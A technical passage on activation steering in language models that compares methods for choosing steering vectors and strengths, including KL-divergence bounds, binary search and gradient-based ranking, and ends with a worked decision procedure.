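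Entesari and colleagues use the second-order term as a penalty when training a separate steering vector for every token position. Their method, MISVO, samples responses, scores them with a reward model, and moves the vectors towards higher rewards while the penalty limits the divergence. To save computation, it estimates the penalty once from the unsteered model. In tests on preference and coding tasks, MISVO had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

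On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they also measured the divergence, summed over the tokens of unsteered responses:

| Method | Reward | Length of all pushes together | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same method without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on push length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |

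Without the penalty, the pushes were 1.4 times as long but the divergence was 3.4 times as large. If only the length had changed, we would expect the divergence to roughly double, so the direction of the push also mattered. The researchers didn't compare the methods at equal divergences, so the results don't show that MISVO gives the highest reward at a given divergence.

The theory also doesn't guarantee accuracy at these strengths. Entesari and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in their penalty's gradient, but the limit is useful only if B, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, times the length of each push is below about a third. Above that, the permitted error is larger than the gradient itself. If MISVO's total push is spread evenly over 512 tokens, each push has length 15, so B must be below 0.022. But another of their bounds, combined with the measured divergence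 of 47.5, implies that B is at least 0.029, which is too large. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is local, and the evidence for MISVO at practical strengths comes from their experiments.

Azizi and colleagues, in their work on shortening chains of thought, instead try to guarantee that the divergence stays below ε after a push at a middle layer. They use two numbers: a, the length of Jv, and L, an upper limit on how quickly the Jacobian changes along the push. The logits can then change by at most αa + ½Lα² in total length, and

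KL ≤ ¼(αa + ½Lα²)².

They drop one term, solve a cubic equation for α and then apply a safety factor. A simpler solution is available because the right-hand side is a square. Setting it equal to ε gives

α = [√(a² + 4L√ε) − a] / L.

With a = 0.2, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, α is 0.29. Ignoring curvature would give 0.32.

The bound is valid if a and L are correct for the given activation, but Azizi and colleagues' estimates don't ensure this. Their a is a median, so about half of the activations they measured are more sensitive than the rule assumes. Their L is the 95th percentile of the curvature measured at the start of the push, but the proof requires the maximum along the whole path. The proof also assumes that v has length 1, while the paper defines v as an average difference and doesn't mention rescaling it.

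The analysis covers one push at one activation, but the method adds v at every generated token. Earlier pushes affect later tokens through attention, and small changes accumulate over thousands of tokens. Azizi and colleagues don't report the divergence they obtained, so we can't tell whether it stayed below their limit of 0.001.

The bound can also be far too high. If steering raises every logit by 0.01 in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logit change has length 3.2 and the bound is 2.5, but the true divergence is zero because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The variance formula avoids this problem.

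The chosen strengths worked well. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, steering cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reasoning from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. The chosen α was close to the point where stronger steering began to reduce accuracy. But this depends on the choice of the limit ε. If we ignore curvature, an ε ten times as large would have given an α about three times as large, well past that point.

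The user can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring the divergence. The user starts with the α from the variance formula, runs the model on some texts, and multiplies α by the square root of the ratio of the limit to the measured divergence. If the limit is 0.01 and the measured divergence is 0.04, the user halves α and measures again. Texts unrelated to the concept are best, since on other texts some of the divergence is the intended effect.

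### Running the intervention directly

Direct measurement is the best choice when there are only a few vectors and strengths to compare, or when the target is the quality of generated text.

Oozeer and colleagues choose steering strengths by binary search. They start with a wide range, typically 0.1 to 1,024, and steer the model with a value from the middle. If a language model judges the output coherent, they continue in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. After 12 rounds, they keep the largest strength that produced coherent output, which may be more than the user needs. The search is reliable only if text that has become incoherent stays incoherent at higher strengths.

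With a large number of candidates, the gradient can reduce the number of runs. Suppose that a user wants the best of 1,000 vectors for raising one logit difference on one text:

1. Calculate g once and rank all 1,000 vectors by g·v, scaled to the strength each will use.
2. Run the 50 vectors with the highest estimates and rank them again by measured effect.
3. Run 50 vectors chosen at random from the other 950.

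This takes about as much compute as 103 forward passes, compared with 1,001 for running every vector. The last step checks whether the shortlist is missing good vectors. If none of the 50 random vectors beats the shortlist, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the other 950 would, which could still mean around 55 missed vectors. A larger random sample would lower that limit. If several random vectors do beat the shortlist, the gradient is unreliable for choosing vectors, and the user should run more candidates.

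### A decision procedure

The adequate method that takes the least compute depends on whether the user wants to rank steering interventions, find the size of an effect, or control what the model writes.

1. To rank many vectors, layers or positions, use the first-order estimate, then run a shortlist and a random sample. If there are only a few candidates, run them all.
2. To find the size of an effect, run the push at the intended strength. If that is too expensive for every text, use the estimate for a logit difference and check it on a sample. Use integrated gradients only to divide the effect among its parts.
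3. To control the model's output, first check the sign of the effect on individual prompts. If it is consistent, choose α by measuring both the behaviour and the KL divergence.
4. If the sign varies with a known property, such as genre, use a separate vector for each group. If it varies in a way the user can't identify in advance, try a direction that depends on the activation, and compare it with a trained fixed vector and with a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.

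Suppose a user wants to raise the logit of "discharge" relative to "release" by 2 in legal, medical and poetic text. The model has 30 layers, and the user has 20 texts per genre and a difference-of-means vector for each layer.

Choosing a layer is a ranking problem. One forward and one backward pass per text gives the estimate at all 30 layers, which for 60 texts takes about as much compute as 180 forward passes. Testing the three most promising layers on all 60 texts takes another 180 passes, while testing every layer would take 1,800.

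At the best layer, the average slopes are 2.0 for legal text, 0.5 for medical text and −0.4 for poetry, as in the earlier example. The estimated strengths for raising the logit difference by 2 are therefore 1 for legal text and 4 for medical text. When the user applies them, the logit difference rises by 1.9 in legal text, which is close enough to the target. In medical text it rises by only 1.2, and it stays there at α = 6 and α = 8. Integrated gradients would reproduce the 1.2 with more computation, but wouldn't raise it. The user needs a different vector or layer for medical text, and could start with a vector built from medical examples.

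In poetry, even a tiny push has an effect with the wrong sign on average, so a weaker push won't help. If the slopes are negative in nearly all the poems, the user can build a separate vector from poems. If the signs are mixed, a single vector for poetry will fail too, and the user can try a direction that depends on the activation and test it on held-out poems.

The legal steering vector still has to stay within a limit on side effects. Suppose the user allows a KL divergence of 0.1 on unrelated legal text and measures 0.16 at α = 1. Multiplying by √(0.1/0.16) reduces α to 0.79, where the logit difference rises by about 1.5. The user then has to accept the smaller effect, allow more divergence or look for a better vector.
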